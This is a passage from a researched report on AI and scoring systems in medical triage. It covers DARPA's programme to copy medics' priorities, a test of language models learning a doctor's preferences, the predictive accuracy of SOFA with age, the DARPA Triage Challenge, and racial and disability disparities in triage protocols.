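People without medical training also trusted AI systems more when the systems agreed with them. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) tested 263 civilians and found that the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high when the AI made the same choice as the participant. Explanations helped most when the AI and the participant already agreed.

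These results suggest that people trust decision-makers who agree with them, but agreement doesn't make the decisions good. A medic with poor judgement might trust a machine that shares it, and automation bias could make the medic even less likely to check the machine's decisions. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) argues that AI systems will often need to detect and counter people's tendency to trust them too much. A machine with the commander's exact priorities can still choose the wrong patient if it misjudges who is bleeding to death. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that anyone delegating a decision should also weigh how accurate the system's beliefs are and which actions it can take.

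### The British trials and the move to cybersecurity

In October 2025, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) used the programme's methods in trials with military medics at Colchester and Brize Norton. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, the researchers measured participants' priorities first in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality simulations of mass-casualty incidents. They looked at merit focus, affiliation focus, and the quality and quantity of life that patients might gain. An AI system then played a lead medic whose priorities either matched the participant's or did not, and participants decided whether they would delegate to that medic. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI.

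Dstl's March 2026 announcement gives no results. UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* reported that the analysis was still under way, and no findings seem to have appeared since.

Cohn and colleagues also concealed the AI, which lets researchers measure the effect of shared priorities separately from people's opinions of machines. But a commander in a real hospital would know they were delegating to an AI, and that could change the result. Smith and colleagues cite one study in which people preferred humans to machines for life-and-death decisions in medicine and the military, and another in which people were more willing to delegate to an AI because it had no motives of its own.

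The difference also raises a doubt about whether AI should copy people at all. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) cites research showing that people do not always judge humans and AI systems alike. A family might forgive an exhausted medic for treating a friend first but not forgive a machine programmed to do so. Repeating the trials with the AI identified from the start would show whether the medics still trust it.

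The original plan was to study small military units first and mass casualties second. Kitware reports that the second phase began in April 2025 and extended the work to cybersecurity, where a system must balance keeping data secret, accurate and available. The research did cover mass casualties, in the British scenarios and in the search-or-stay attribute. But the results published so far come from simulations, not from a crowded civilian hospital.

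### When teaching a model a doctor's preferences made it worse

One simple way to try to make a model copy a person's decisions is to show it examples of them. Kohane (2024), in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested this with an everyday form of rationing, in which two patients want a doctor's only free appointment tomorrow. Kohane, a physician, chose between the patients in 200 invented pairs. Three models that were current at the time each judged the same pairs three times, first without examples and then after seeing his decisions on 100 other pairs.

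The table gives average kappa values, which measure agreement beyond chance.

| Model | Agreement with Kohane, before examples | After | Agreement between the model's own runs, before examples | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.26 | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| Gemini Advanced | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.09 | −0.16 |

Only GPT-4o agreed more with Kohane after seeing the examples. The other two models agreed with him less, and their own answers became less consistent. The results varied so much between runs that some of these changes could be noise, and the study used one doctor's preferences about clinic appointments. Even so, none of the models came close to copying him.

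The models did better when the patients differed clearly. In a smaller test comparing people with mild, serious and life-shortening conditions, Claude matched Kohane's ordering perfectly without any examples. Kohane then changed the rule to put everyone with eye pain first. After the models saw examples of the new ordering, GPT-4o's agreement fell from 0.25 to 0.17, Gemini's rose from 0.01 to 0.08 and Claude's stayed at 0.31. This matters for DARPA's plan because a commander whose priorities change between operations needs a system that can learn the new ones.

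Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Kohane's test with 2026 models, which might do much better. The closest later evidence comes from Adams and colleagues, who used different data and smaller models. Showing those models examples of correct choices made no significant difference, but showing them how to score each option helped slightly. That favours Kitware's method of scoring the options first and then choosing by arithmetic over relying on a model to infer someone's values from their decisions.

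### Copying favouritism

An AI that faithfully copies a medic's priorities also copies the medic's prejudices. Affiliation focus is a preference for one's own unit, and a strong merit focus can mean blaming patients for their injuries. Hu and colleagues' own definition of fairness rules out valuing people differently because of their group or past actions, so both tendencies would count as unfair. The American Medical Association's code also forbids allocating scarce care according to a patient's contribution to the illness. Experts may disagree about the right answer, but that doesn't make every answer acceptable.

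The researchers could measure favouritism without endorsing it, because they needed attributes on which medics differ to test whether alignment affects trust. Cohn and colleagues also warn that personalisation could amplify individual biases, for example by giving severely disabled patients lower priority on behalf of a medic who cares strongly about quality of life. They say official doctrine and ethical standards should limit what the system may copy.

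The programme's managers have also offered human control as a safeguard. In DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023), Matt Turek, then the programme manager, said he expected the research to support both fully automated decisions and semi-automated decisions that people could override. Overriding protects patients only if someone is monitoring the system, and the original call excluded systems that depended on such monitoring.

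Limits set by doctrine are a better reply, but they narrow the proposal. If a hospital forbids favouritism and blame, designers can remove the attributes that invite them or fix those attributes at the same value for everyone. On those points, the machine then follows the hospital's rule instead of copying a person. Delegating to a copy of a trusted person's priorities is easiest to defend on the remaining questions, where reasonable medics differ without treating anyone as less deserving, such as whether to keep searching a collapsed building or stay with the survivors already found.

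### The patients' side

All these trials asked the people who might delegate a decision, not the patients whose lives would depend on it. A medic's trust is no substitute for the patients' consent. *Who is more trustworthy?* notes that many studies have found patients prefer human triage doctors to AI ones. Soldiers at least serve under a commander with recognised authority over the hospital, but flood victims have not agreed to have one doctor's priorities applied to all of them. They might reasonably object if their chance of a ventilator depended on whose profile the hospital had loaded that day.

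Doctors who ration care do not wait for every patient's consent either, and in a disaster they could hardly do so. But a profile of one doctor's priorities is harder to challenge beforehand than a public rule, unless the hospital publishes it. Publication could be uncomfortable for a doctor whose answers showed a strong preference for their own colleagues.

McVay and colleagues suggest another use, helping a patient's advocate by taking into account the patient's own lifestyle and treatment priorities. The system would then be copying the priorities of the person who bears the consequences. It could help doctors honour an unconscious patient's wish to refuse a ventilator, but it could not decide which of two patients should get a ventilator they both want.

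## Whether predictions of survival are accurate enough

Rankings, weighted lotteries and machines that copy a commander's priorities all depend on estimates of who will survive. During COVID-19, the score that most American plans relied on was barely better than guessing in some hospitals. Adding patients' ages improved it, but in more than a third of pairs where one patient lived and the other died, it still ranked the patient who died as more likely to survive.

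### Two meanings of accuracy

One kind of accuracy is putting patients in the right order. Researchers measure it with the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a score rates a random survivor as more likely to survive than a random patient who died. Suppose five patients go on ventilators. Three with SOFA scores of 3, 6 and 9 survive, and two with scores of 8 and 12 die. Pairing each survivor with each patient who died gives six pairs. The survivor had the lower, and therefore better, score in every pair except 9 and 8, so the AUC is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. A tied pair would count as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

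Calibration is the agreement between predicted and actual death rates. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk of dying and 20 die, it is well calibrated overall. But it can still be wrong about groups. If 5 of the 50 younger patients and 15 of the 50 older patients die, the groups' death rates are 10% and 30%, not the predicted 20%.

A model can have a good AUC and poor calibration, or the reverse. Halving every risk predicted by a well-calibrated model keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change, but the predictions are now too low. Predicting the average risk for every patient gives perfect overall calibration but an AUC of 0.5. Triage often needs both good ordering and good calibration. The order determines who goes first, but the Pittsburgh framework also gives different points for risks below and above 25%, so the predicted risks have to be about right.

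### SOFA alone, and SOFA with age

A patient with COVID-19 may have only one failing organ, the lungs, which can add at most 4 points to a SOFA score. The total can therefore be low even when the patient is in great danger. Two studies compared SOFA with age alone. Raschke and colleagues (2021) studied patients with COVID-19 pneumonia who needed ventilators, and Keller and colleagues (2022) used records from 86 American healthcare systems. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) reports that SOFA scores from before patients went on ventilators predicted death poorly, and that age predicted it better.

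Hermsen and colleagues tested the two together. They used records of 7,660 patients and 16,711 episodes of life support from 22 hospitals around Chicago and St Louis between March 2020 and March 2022. An episode began when a patient received a ventilator (including mask ventilators), drugs for shock, or high levels of oxygen for badly failing lungs. It ended once the patient had gone more than eight hours without any of these. To imitate a severe surge, the researchers sampled the records so that 90% of admissions were positive for COVID-19. They counted patients as deaths if they died in intensive care or went to a hospice at the end of an episode.

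For each episode, they added up the worst points for each organ in the 48 hours before life support began. They then fitted a formula to the 12 hospitals in the Chicago area:

combined score = SOFA + 0.26 × (age − 18)

Each additional ten years of age adds as much to the total as 2.6 SOFA points. A 30-year-old with a SOFA score of 12 gets a total of 15.1, and a 70-year-old with a SOFA score of 4 gets 17.5. The 30-year-old goes first because the lower total has priority. Under New York State's cut-offs, which use SOFA without age, the 30-year-old would be in the lowest priority group and the 70-year-old in the highest.

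The table shows the AUCs. The St Louis column is the real test, because those ten hospitals played no part in fitting the formula.

| Score | Chicago area | St Louis area |
|---|---|---|
| SOFA with age | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| SOFA alone | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| SOFA in New York's three groups | 0.57 | 0.51 |

(The study's abstract gives 0.66 for SOFA with age in St Louis, apparently by mistake.) Sorting patients into groups loses information, and many American plans use groups like New York's. In St Louis, those groups separated survivors from non-survivors hardly better than chance.

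SOFA was also badly calibrated by age. In St Louis, it predicted that 13% of episodes among patients under 40 would end in death, but only 5% did. Among patients over 80, it predicted 14%, but 31% did. The younger group had the higher average SOFA score, 6.25 against 5.30, so a ranking by SOFA would tend to give them lower priority than older patients who were six times as likely to die. When age was added to the formula, predicted and actual death rates agreed well overall and in nearly every age group.

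The formula is less convincing at the extremes. It would put a 20-year-old with a SOFA score of 17 ahead of an 80-year-old with a score of 2. Only about 5% of the Chicago episodes had SOFA scores above 11, so there is little evidence that this order is right. Hermsen and colleagues also found that far more patients in St Louis had the maximum SOFA points for the brain. They suggest that differences in patients and record-keeping may explain why SOFA did worse there. A formula borrowed from another city may therefore be less accurate in a hospital that adopts it.

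The Pittsburgh tie-breaker favours younger people because they have had less of life. Using age to predict survival is a different reason for considering age, but it can have the same effect on an older patient. An unusually fit 80-year-old starts 16 points behind an 18-year-old because of how often other 80-year-olds die. Govind Persad, who co-wrote the study, had already argued in 2009 for a system that favours younger people, but the finding about prediction does not depend on that view.

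Many states dropped age from their plans or gave it less weight after the federal civil rights office issued its guidance in 2020. Hermsen and colleagues reply that the guidance was not binding and that no court tested it. They add that the Age Discrimination Act of 1975 permits using age as a stand-in for something that is impractical to measure directly, and argue that the chance of surviving the next few weeks qualifies.

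### What an AUC of 0.62 means for two patients

A prediction can be very useful for planning the care of a group of patients but nearly useless for choosing between two of them. If 1,000 patients each have a 14% risk of dying, a hospital can plan for about 140 deaths and will usually see between 120 and 160. That forecast helps the hospital order drugs and arrange staff, but it doesn't help a triage officer tell which patients will die.

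The St Louis results can be used to estimate how many lives a score would save. About 14% of life-support episodes there ended in death. Suppose two patients from such a population need the same ventilator and will die without it. In 74 of 100 such choices, either patient would survive with the ventilator, and in 2 neither would. The choice affects the number of survivors only in the other 24, and the AUC is the share of those in which following the score would save a life.

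| Method | Right choices out of 24 | Survivors per 100 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 12 | 86 |
| SOFA alone (AUC 0.54) | 13 | 87 |
| SOFA with age (AUC 0.62) | 15 | 89 |
| Perfect prediction | 24 | 98 |

So SOFA alone would save about one more person per 100 choices than drawing lots, and SOFA with age about three more. An equal lottery lost 30 lives per 100 choices when the patients had known survival chances of 80%, 50% and 20%. Much of the case against lotteries therefore depends on having better predictions than SOFA provides, even with age.

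The calculation uses random pairs of patients, so it may understate how useful the scores are. A team would gain more from using a score to choose one patient out of twenty than one out of two. The gain also grows when more patients die despite treatment. If half of treated patients died, a score with the same AUC of 0.62 would save about six more people per 100 choices than a lottery.

### Two guidelines that chose different patients

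*Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* shows how much triage depends on the rule built around a score. The 2020 study applied New York State's protocol and White and Lo's original proposal to 40,439 admissions of patients on ventilators at 208 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. New York's protocol puts patients in the lowest-priority group if their SOFA score is above 11 or they have one of a few listed conditions, such as a cardiac arrest that does not respond to treatment. White and Lo's proposal added points for SOFA score to points for long-term illnesses, such as severe lung disease or dementia.

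New York's rules gave the lowest priority to 8.9% of admissions, and White and Lo's rules gave it to 4.3%. Only 655 admissions, or 1.6%, were in the lowest-priority group under both, and kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.20. Of the 3,612 admissions in New York's lowest-priority group, 1,434 were in White and Lo's highest-priority group.

Part of this disagreement was deliberate rather than the result of error. New York's protocol considers only whether a patient will survive the present illness, while White and Lo also gave weight to survival over the following years. A patient with advanced dementia and mild pneumonia could reasonably rank high under New York's protocol and low under White and Lo's.

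Survival is a more direct test. In New York's lowest-priority group, 39% of patients left hospital alive, compared with 56% in White and Lo's. All of them had received ventilators, because nobody was rationing at the time. Refusing ventilators to White and Lo's lowest-priority group would have turned away more patients who lived than patients who died, and freed 5% of ventilator hours. New York's rules would have freed 10.5%.

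The scores also depended on when staff took the measurements. When the researchers replaced each patient's earliest values in intensive care with the worst values from the first 24 hours, the SOFA score changed for 60% of admissions, and by at least 2 points for 19%. New York's lowest group grew from 8.9% to 11.3%. The published New York rules also left out patients with a SOFA score of exactly 7, so the researchers had to decide which group to put them in. A computer would have applied either protocol without arithmetic mistakes, but someone would still have had to decide which measurements to use and where to place those patients.

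### Why a learned model can fail in a disaster

A learned model can have thousands of inputs, compared with two for SOFA with age. Hermsen and colleagues accept that more sophisticated models may predict death better, though they knew of no hospital that had used one to ration life support. Such a model works well as long as new patients resemble those it learned from and the hospital treats them the same way, but a disaster can change both the patients and their treatment.

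The risk of miscalibration is clearest with a new disease. A model fitted to records from before 2020 had no data on patients with COVID-19. Even during the pandemic, death rates differed between hospitals, with 23% of life-support episodes ending in death in the Chicago hospitals and 14% in St Louis. Hermsen and colleagues adjusted their predictions to the St Louis death rate before they checked calibration there. A hospital in the first week of an unfamiliar epidemic cannot make that adjustment, because it doesn't yet know the death rate. Its model might still put patients in roughly the right order, but if the hospital refused care to everyone whose predicted risk of death was above a fixed percentage, it could exclude far too many people, or too few.

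Predictions can also become less accurate when treatment changes. APACHE IV, an older and more detailed severity score, predicted that 28% of the patients in the two-guideline comparison would die in hospital, and about 24% did. One possible reason is that care has improved since the score was developed. In a disaster, the score could instead predict too few deaths, because ventilators save fewer people when one nurse has to watch ten ventilated patients. None of the 22 hospitals in the age study ran out of ventilators, so the study's death rates come from patients who got the care they needed.

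Missing data can also make predictions less accurate. Hermsen and colleagues gave 0 points, the score for a healthy organ, to anything that staff had never measured, reasoning that clinicians in a crisis would add up whatever they had. A patient with failing kidneys and no blood test therefore scores as healthier than an identical patient who had the test, and gets higher priority. Missing tests can mislead a learned model in a subtler way. On an ordinary day, doctors order certain tests mainly when they are worried, so a model may learn to treat a missing test as a good sign. If the laboratory floods and every patient's tests are missing, the model may then underestimate how sick patients are.

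The hardest problem is that past deaths partly reflect past decisions to stop treatment. In the first day of intensive care, 22% of New York's lowest priority group had a do-not-resuscitate order or some other limit on their care. By the time they left intensive care or died there, 47% did. In the highest priority group, the share rose from 11% to 22%. Many of these limits were surely what the patients wanted, and many of the patients would have died anyway. But a model trained on such records cannot distinguish patients whom nothing could save from those whose doctors stopped treatment because they expected them to die. It would predict death for both, and doctors who trusted the prediction might stop treating similar patients earlier.

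Rationing makes a model's mistakes harder to detect. If a team refuses someone a ventilator because a model predicts death, the patient dies and the prediction appears correct, even if treatment would have saved them. The French researchers could find survivors among the patients their protocol would have ranked lowest only because the hospitals had treated everyone. Once a hospital follows a model's advice, it loses the evidence it needs to find such mistakes.

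### Clinicians and language models

A weak score could still be worth using if clinicians predict survival even less well. The Mount Sinai comparison of nurses with a model doesn't settle whether they do, because it tested predictions of hospital admission, which are easier and which staff make every day. The São Paulo doctors disagreed about survival, so some of them were wrong, but that doesn't show whether an experienced doctor at the bedside would predict better than SOFA with age, whose AUC of 0.62 should not be hard to beat.

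Most tests of language models have measured how well they judge urgency, not how well they predict survival. Lai's prototype and ChatGPT Health, for example, had to judge how soon each patient needed care. A patient with a cut artery and a patient with a massive stroke may both need a doctor immediately, although the first has a much better chance of surviving. A model could therefore assign urgency perfectly and still not help decide who should get the last ventilator.

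A fair test would ask the model and the treating doctors to estimate each patient's chance of survival from real records as they stood before treatment, then compare both estimates with what happened. Researchers would have to remove later notes that reveal the outcome. They would also have to use records the model had not seen in training, which rules out some of the public databases this field depends on.

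### Predicting what injured people need

After a bombing or an earthquake, responders often first need to know which casualties need a particular treatment soon. The DARPA Triage Challenge, a prize competition with events in 2024, 2025 and 2026, tested machines on this task. In its data competition, teams wrote algorithms to predict life-saving interventions for trauma patients. DARPA's *Tackling Complex Data* groups these interventions into six kinds, including blood products, help with breathing and the control of bleeding. The teams trained their algorithms on records from more than 6,000 real cases. DARPA corrupted some of the data with noise and failed sensors to imitate conditions on a battlefield or in an ambulance.

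The results use balanced accuracy, which averages the share of patients needing an intervention whom the algorithm finds and the share of the others whom it correctly clears. Guessing gives 50%. Suppose 10 of 100 casualties need blood, and an algorithm finds 7 of the 10 and clears 72 of the other 90. Its balanced accuracy is the average of 70% and 80%, or 75%. But 18 of the 25 people it flags do not need blood. Those false alarms matter little when blood is plentiful, but they could use up the supply when only ten units are left.

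Nine teams competed in 2025. The table shows how many exceeded 80% balanced accuracy with each of three amounts of information. The programme manager, Pamplin, presented the figures in *DARPA Triage Challenge*.

| Intervention | Vital signs only | With basic health records | With fuller health records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood products | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Airway and breathing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Brain treatments | 2 | 4 | 3 |
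| Emergency surgery to limit damage | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Relieving pressure in the chest | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bleeding control | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With vital signs alone, no team passed 80% on five of the six predictions. This test is the closest to a disaster, where a rescuer may know a stranger's pulse and breathing but not their medical history. The algorithms were still useful, since five teams passed 70% on blood products, breathing and brain treatments with the same information. Fuller records helped the best teams reach 80% but did not greatly improve the results.

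The competition scored predictions against the treatments patients had received, so a patient who needed a tourniquet but never got one counted as not needing it. These labels have the same weakness as the records of deaths in intensive care.

The 2026 final was harder. According to DARPA's *Predicting the Future of Trauma Care*, teams first had to use the first five minutes of care before hospital to predict interventions hours later. They then had to predict needs over the next 20 minutes as new data arrived, and finally adjust their recommendations to the supplies available, which is close to rationing. The team Disruptors won the $1 million prize, but DARPA's announcement gives no accuracy figures, so it is unclear how much the algorithms have improved since 2025.

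### The robots' final in November 2026

Other teams in the challenge used drones and ground robots to find and examine casualties. Actors with realistic make-up played the injured and wore sensors that recorded their true heart and breathing rates. The machines had to estimate those rates from a distance, for example by using radar or tiny colour changes in video. Some teams also had their machines ask casualties questions aloud and used a language model to analyse the replies.

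*DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) describes the challenge's final at Disaster City, a training site in Texas. The final simulated a tornado at an open-air market with 54 casualties, some trapped in collapsed buildings and cellars. RoboScout, a University of Maryland team, sent in custom-built drones and three four-legged Spot robots. The team won the $1.5 million grand prize, which DARPA awarded for the most lives saved when machines and medics worked together.

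These were simulated lives. The medics entered five minutes after the machines and could use whatever the machines had reported. DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* gives the scoring for this part of the final:

| What the judges measured | Weight |
|---|---|
| Severely injured casualties whom medics treated before they would have died | 20% |
| Fast and accurate location of casualties by machines | 25% |
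| Fast and accurate first triage by machines | 25% |
| Correct priorities for evacuation | 15% |
| Correct choice of casualties for the first evacuation vehicles | 15% |

Half the basic score rewarded the machines' own work, and only a fifth directly measured whether medics reached the worst injured in time. Teams could earn 15 extra points if their machines ran autonomously at least 60% of the time.

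Four tests measured the machines' skills separately. A rival team, DART, won three of them: finding casualties, rapid triage and detailed assessment of injuries. RoboScout won the fourth, on vital signs. DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* reports that DART had also beaten RoboScout in 2024 and 2025. Yet RoboScout did better once medics were involved. One final is not enough to explain why, but it suggests that a hospital or rescue service should not choose a system on its component scores alone.

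The robots may help most by finding casualties, since medics can't rank people they don't know about. The location test deducted points for false alarms because they also do harm, as when a medic climbs into a cellar to reach a victim who isn't there instead of treating someone who is hurt. The prize compared the teams with one another. To find out how many more casualties the robots helped to save, DARPA would have to run the same disaster with medics working alone.

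## Who loses under triage scores, and whether that can be repaired

Errors in predicting survival affect some groups of patients more than others. Critics of triage scores make three separate complaints, and fixing one problem can leave the others in place. The first is that a score can be miscalibrated, overestimating a group's risk of death so that its members wait behind people with worse prospects. This error may not show up in a hospital's overall figures. The second is that a score can correctly predict a higher risk of death for a group whose members are sicker because of poverty or poor care. The third is that the rules can exclude a group outright, whatever its members' chance of survival.

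### SOFA and Black patients

Most of the evidence on miscalibration concerns SOFA and Black patients in the United States. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, studied 111,885 intensive care stays by 95,549 patients at 118 hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Black patients accounted for 16,688 of the stays. Black and white patients had the same median score, 4. But among patients with scores below 6, the highest-priority group under a system developed in Pennsylvania, 2.7% of Black patients died, compared with 3.8% of white patients.

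To estimate how many Black patients would lose out, the researchers raised the cut-off for Black patients by two points, which made the death rate among those who qualified match that of the white patients who qualified. By this measure, in a shortage so severe that only the highest-priority group got treatment, the system would have wrongly given Black patients lower priority in 2,601 stays, or 15.6% of the total. In a mild shortage, where only the lowest-priority group went without treatment, it would have done so in 379 stays, more than half of the 669 in which a Black patient would have gone without.

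The larger number probably overstates the harm. The 2,601 stays were for Black patients with scores of 6 or 7, and the published totals imply that about 9.4% ended in death. White patients with the same scores died in 11.1% of stays, so SOFA did overestimate the Black patients' risk. But white patients with scores below 6 died in only 3.8% of stays. Moving all 2,601 into the highest-priority group would therefore put many Black patients ahead of white patients whose risk was only slightly higher.

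Other studies found errors in the same direction. *Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises* (Ashana, Anesi and colleagues, 2021) tested SOFA and LAPS2. The Pittsburgh drafters preferred LAPS2 partly because they considered SOFA biased. LAPS2 was better calibrated, but both scores overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients. In the paper's simulation, 9.4% of all Black patients were wrongly denied the highest priority. A study of 166,751 intensive care patients found that SOFA and two other severity scores overpredicted deaths, particularly among Black and Hispanic patients. According to a summary in the Indiana Clinical and Translational Sciences Institute's *Crisis Standards of Care*, the researchers urged extreme caution about using any of the three for triage.

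SOFA ignores age, which may explain part of the racial error. Black patients in Miller's study were almost eight years younger on average than white patients. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* (Roy, Showstark and colleagues, 2021) reported a wider gap among 2,554 patients with COVID-19 in the Yale New Haven hospitals, where the median age was 62 for Black patients and 75 for white patients. Black patients there were more likely than white patients to have scores of 6 or above (19% against 13%) but less likely to die (11% against 15%). When Miller and colleagues adjusted for age, other illnesses and diagnosis, a small racial difference remained.

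### Why some studies found little or no disparity

Gershengorn, Holt and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation*, scored 1,127 patients at two hospitals where University of Miami doctors work and found no link between race and priority. But they compared only the scores and did not check whether patients of different races with equal scores survived equally often. Comparing only scores would have shown little disparity in Miller's data too, since 66.9% of Black patients' stays and 68.0% of white patients' stays qualified for the highest priority. The disparity in Miller's data appeared only when the researchers looked at who died.

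Comparing AUCs can also miss the problem. *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* (Bradley, Wallace and colleagues, 2026) compared seven pneumonia scores in 8,259 Black and white patients in Louisville. Six had similar AUCs for both groups, and the seventh had a higher AUC for Black patients. But each group's AUC measures only how well a score ranks patients within that group. If a score wrongly added two points to every Black patient, its AUC among Black patients would not change, but they would all drop in a queue shared with white patients.

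The newest evidence on SOFA-2, the 2025 update of SOFA, is more reassuring because it includes calibration. Ellen, Hao and colleagues applied the score to 64,015 admissions at one Boston hospital in *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* (2026). AUC and calibration differed little by recorded race. The AUC was slightly lower for patients who did not speak English (0.73) than for those who did (0.77).

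Results also depend on who reaches a hospital. *Simulation of Ventilator Allocation in Critically Ill Patients with COVID-19* (Bhavani, Luo and colleagues, 2021) used records of 998 patients on ventilators in the Chicago area. The average SOFA score was 9.2 for Black patients and 7.5 for white patients. In a simulated shortage with one ventilator for every two patients, 29% of Black patients survived under a SOFA ranking, compared with 33% of all patients. Under a lottery, survival did not differ significantly by race.

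*Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* (Herington, Shand and colleagues, 2024) ran a similar simulation with 3,707 ventilator admissions in Rochester, New York, about a third of them with COVID-19. White patients there had slightly higher SOFA scores than Black patients, and a SOFA ranking gave Black patients slightly more than their share of ventilators. The researchers suspect that sicker Black and Hispanic patients went to the city's other large hospital system. A state that tested its protocol only in Rochester would have missed the harm found in Chicago.

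### How chronic kidney disease raises a score

SOFA's kidney points, which depend largely on creatinine, do not distinguish sudden kidney failure from long-standing kidney disease. Suppose two patients have the same pneumonia, and each has 4 points for lungs and circulation combined. One also has chronic kidney disease, with a creatinine level that has been 3.6 mg/dL for years. That adds 3 points, for a total of 7, and moves the patient out of a highest-priority group limited to scores of 5 or lower.

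*Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* (Tolchin, Oladele and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect in 2,320 Yale New Haven patients, most of whom were probably also in Roy's study. Patients with advanced kidney disease averaged a score of 4.7, compared with 2.3 for everyone else. The disease affected 16.2% of the Black patients and 7.5% of the white patients. Some of the extra points are justified, because people with chronic kidney disease are more likely to die of other illnesses.

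Creatinine also tends to be higher in Black patients than in white patients whose kidneys work equally well. In Miller's study, Black patients died less often than white patients with the same kidney points, but more often than white patients with the same clotting points. Miller and colleagues could not establish the cause of either difference, and they warn against treating race as a biological category.

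### Accurate scores and earlier injustice

A high score can also accurately reflect the danger a patient is in. Tolchin and colleagues suggest that COVID-19 may have made Black patients sicker because they had less access to preventive care, or because discrimination had led some to distrust hospitals and arrive later.

Riviello, Dechen and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization*, give the clearest example. In spring 2020, six Boston-area hospitals scored 498 intensive care patients in case they had to ration, though they never did. The lowest-priority group included 12 of 79 Black patients (15.2%) and 34 of 419 others (8.1%). Yet the score predicted deaths about equally well for Black and white patients, and the researchers found no sign of miscalibration in either group. Black patients were sicker, and 72% of them had COVID-19,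 compared with 32% of white patients. The numbers are small, so the study could have missed a modest calibration error, and the difference in priority was barely statistically significant.

The researchers then simulated a shortage among the 244 patients on ventilators, in which only the highest-priority group kept their ventilators. Of the 41 Black patients, 18 (44%) had in fact survived but would have died in the shortage. The same was true of 58 of the 203 other patients (29%).

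Massachusetts changed its rules during the study. The first version added points for serious chronic illnesses, and critics said this would penalise Black and disabled patients. From late April, doctors instead judged whether each patient would probably live another year, or another five. Riviello and colleagues found no significant racial difference in either measure alone, or in SOFA alone. The difference appeared only when they combined the parts, so removing the part critics objected to might not have removed the disparity.

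### Why two measures of fairness conflict

People who worry about miscalibration want patients with equal scores to have equal chances of survival, while those who worry about inherited disadvantage often compare the share of potential survivors the hospital turns away in each group. When groups have different death rates, a score usually cannot be equally accurate for every group and also keep those shares equal.

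Suppose a score sorts 100 patients from each of two neighbourhoods into high and low risk. In both neighbourhoods, 60% of high-risk patients and 10% of low-risk patients die with treatment, so the score is perfectly calibrated in each. In a shortage, the hospital refuses all high-risk patients.

| | Eastside | Westside |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 40 patients: 24 would die, 16 would live | 20 patients: 12 would die, 8 would live |
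| Low risk | 60 patients: 6 would die, 54 would live | 80 patients: 8 would die, 72 would live |
| Death rate with treatment | 30% | 20% |
| Potential survivors refused | 16 of 70 (23%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

An Eastside patient who could have survived is more than twice as likely to be refused, although the score makes no special mistake about Eastside. The reason follows from a formula that holds for any cut-off:

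share of potential survivors refused = (d ÷ (1 − d)) × ((1 − v) ÷ v) × c

Here *d* is the group's death rate with treatment, *v* is the share of refused patients who would have died even with treatment, and *c* is the share refused among all patients who would die even with treatment. Even if *v* and *c* are the same for both groups, the result differs if *d* differs, unless the score never refuses a potential survivor.

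The hospital could bring Eastside's figure down to 10% by refusing only about 18 of its 40 high-risk patients. It would then treat some Eastside patients with a 40% chance of living while refusing every Westside patient with the same chance. Whether that is fair depends on why Eastside's patients are sicker and on whether a hospital should compensate for it in a crisis, which more data cannot settle.

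### Rules that exclude disabled people

Some protocols put disabled people last without relying on a score. In 2020, disability organisations complained about state triage plans to the civil rights office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The complaint against Utah alleged that its plan barred some people from ventilators because of their disabilities and gave others lower priority, according to the Center for Public Representation's *Resolution of Federal Complaint Filed by CPR and Partners Sets National Precedent*.

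The office settled these cases by agreement after states revised their plans. Pennsylvania did so in April 2020 (*OCR Resolves Civil Rights Complaint Against Pennsylvania*, 2020). Tennessee's agreement in June was the fourth (*OCR Resolves Complaint with Tennessee After it Revises its Triage Plans*, 2020), Utah's in August was the seventh (*OCR Resolves Complaint with Utah After it Revised Crisis Standards of Care*, 2020), and Arizona's in May 2021 was the tenth.

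Tennessee did more than delete a list of diagnoses. The Arc, a disability organisation, says the state was the first to explicitly rule out long-term survival as a consideration, so staff may consider only whether death is imminent. Hospitals must also adjust SOFA so that it does not penalise people for an existing condition. For example, SOFA's coma scale gives a worse result to a patient who cannot speak, even if that patient has never spoken and is fully alert. DMC Modesto's *Crisis Standard of Care* tells staff not to add SOFA points for a patient's inability to say intelligible words.

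Britain had a similar dispute over the Clinical Frailty Scale, which runs from 1 (very fit) to 9 (terminally ill) and depends largely on how much help a person needs in daily life. In March 2020, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidance for the health service in England, told hospitals to use the scale for adults on admission. A score of 5 or more was a reason to question whether intensive care was appropriate. But a 30-year-old with cerebral palsy who needs help washing and dressing could score 7 even with a healthy heart and lungs.

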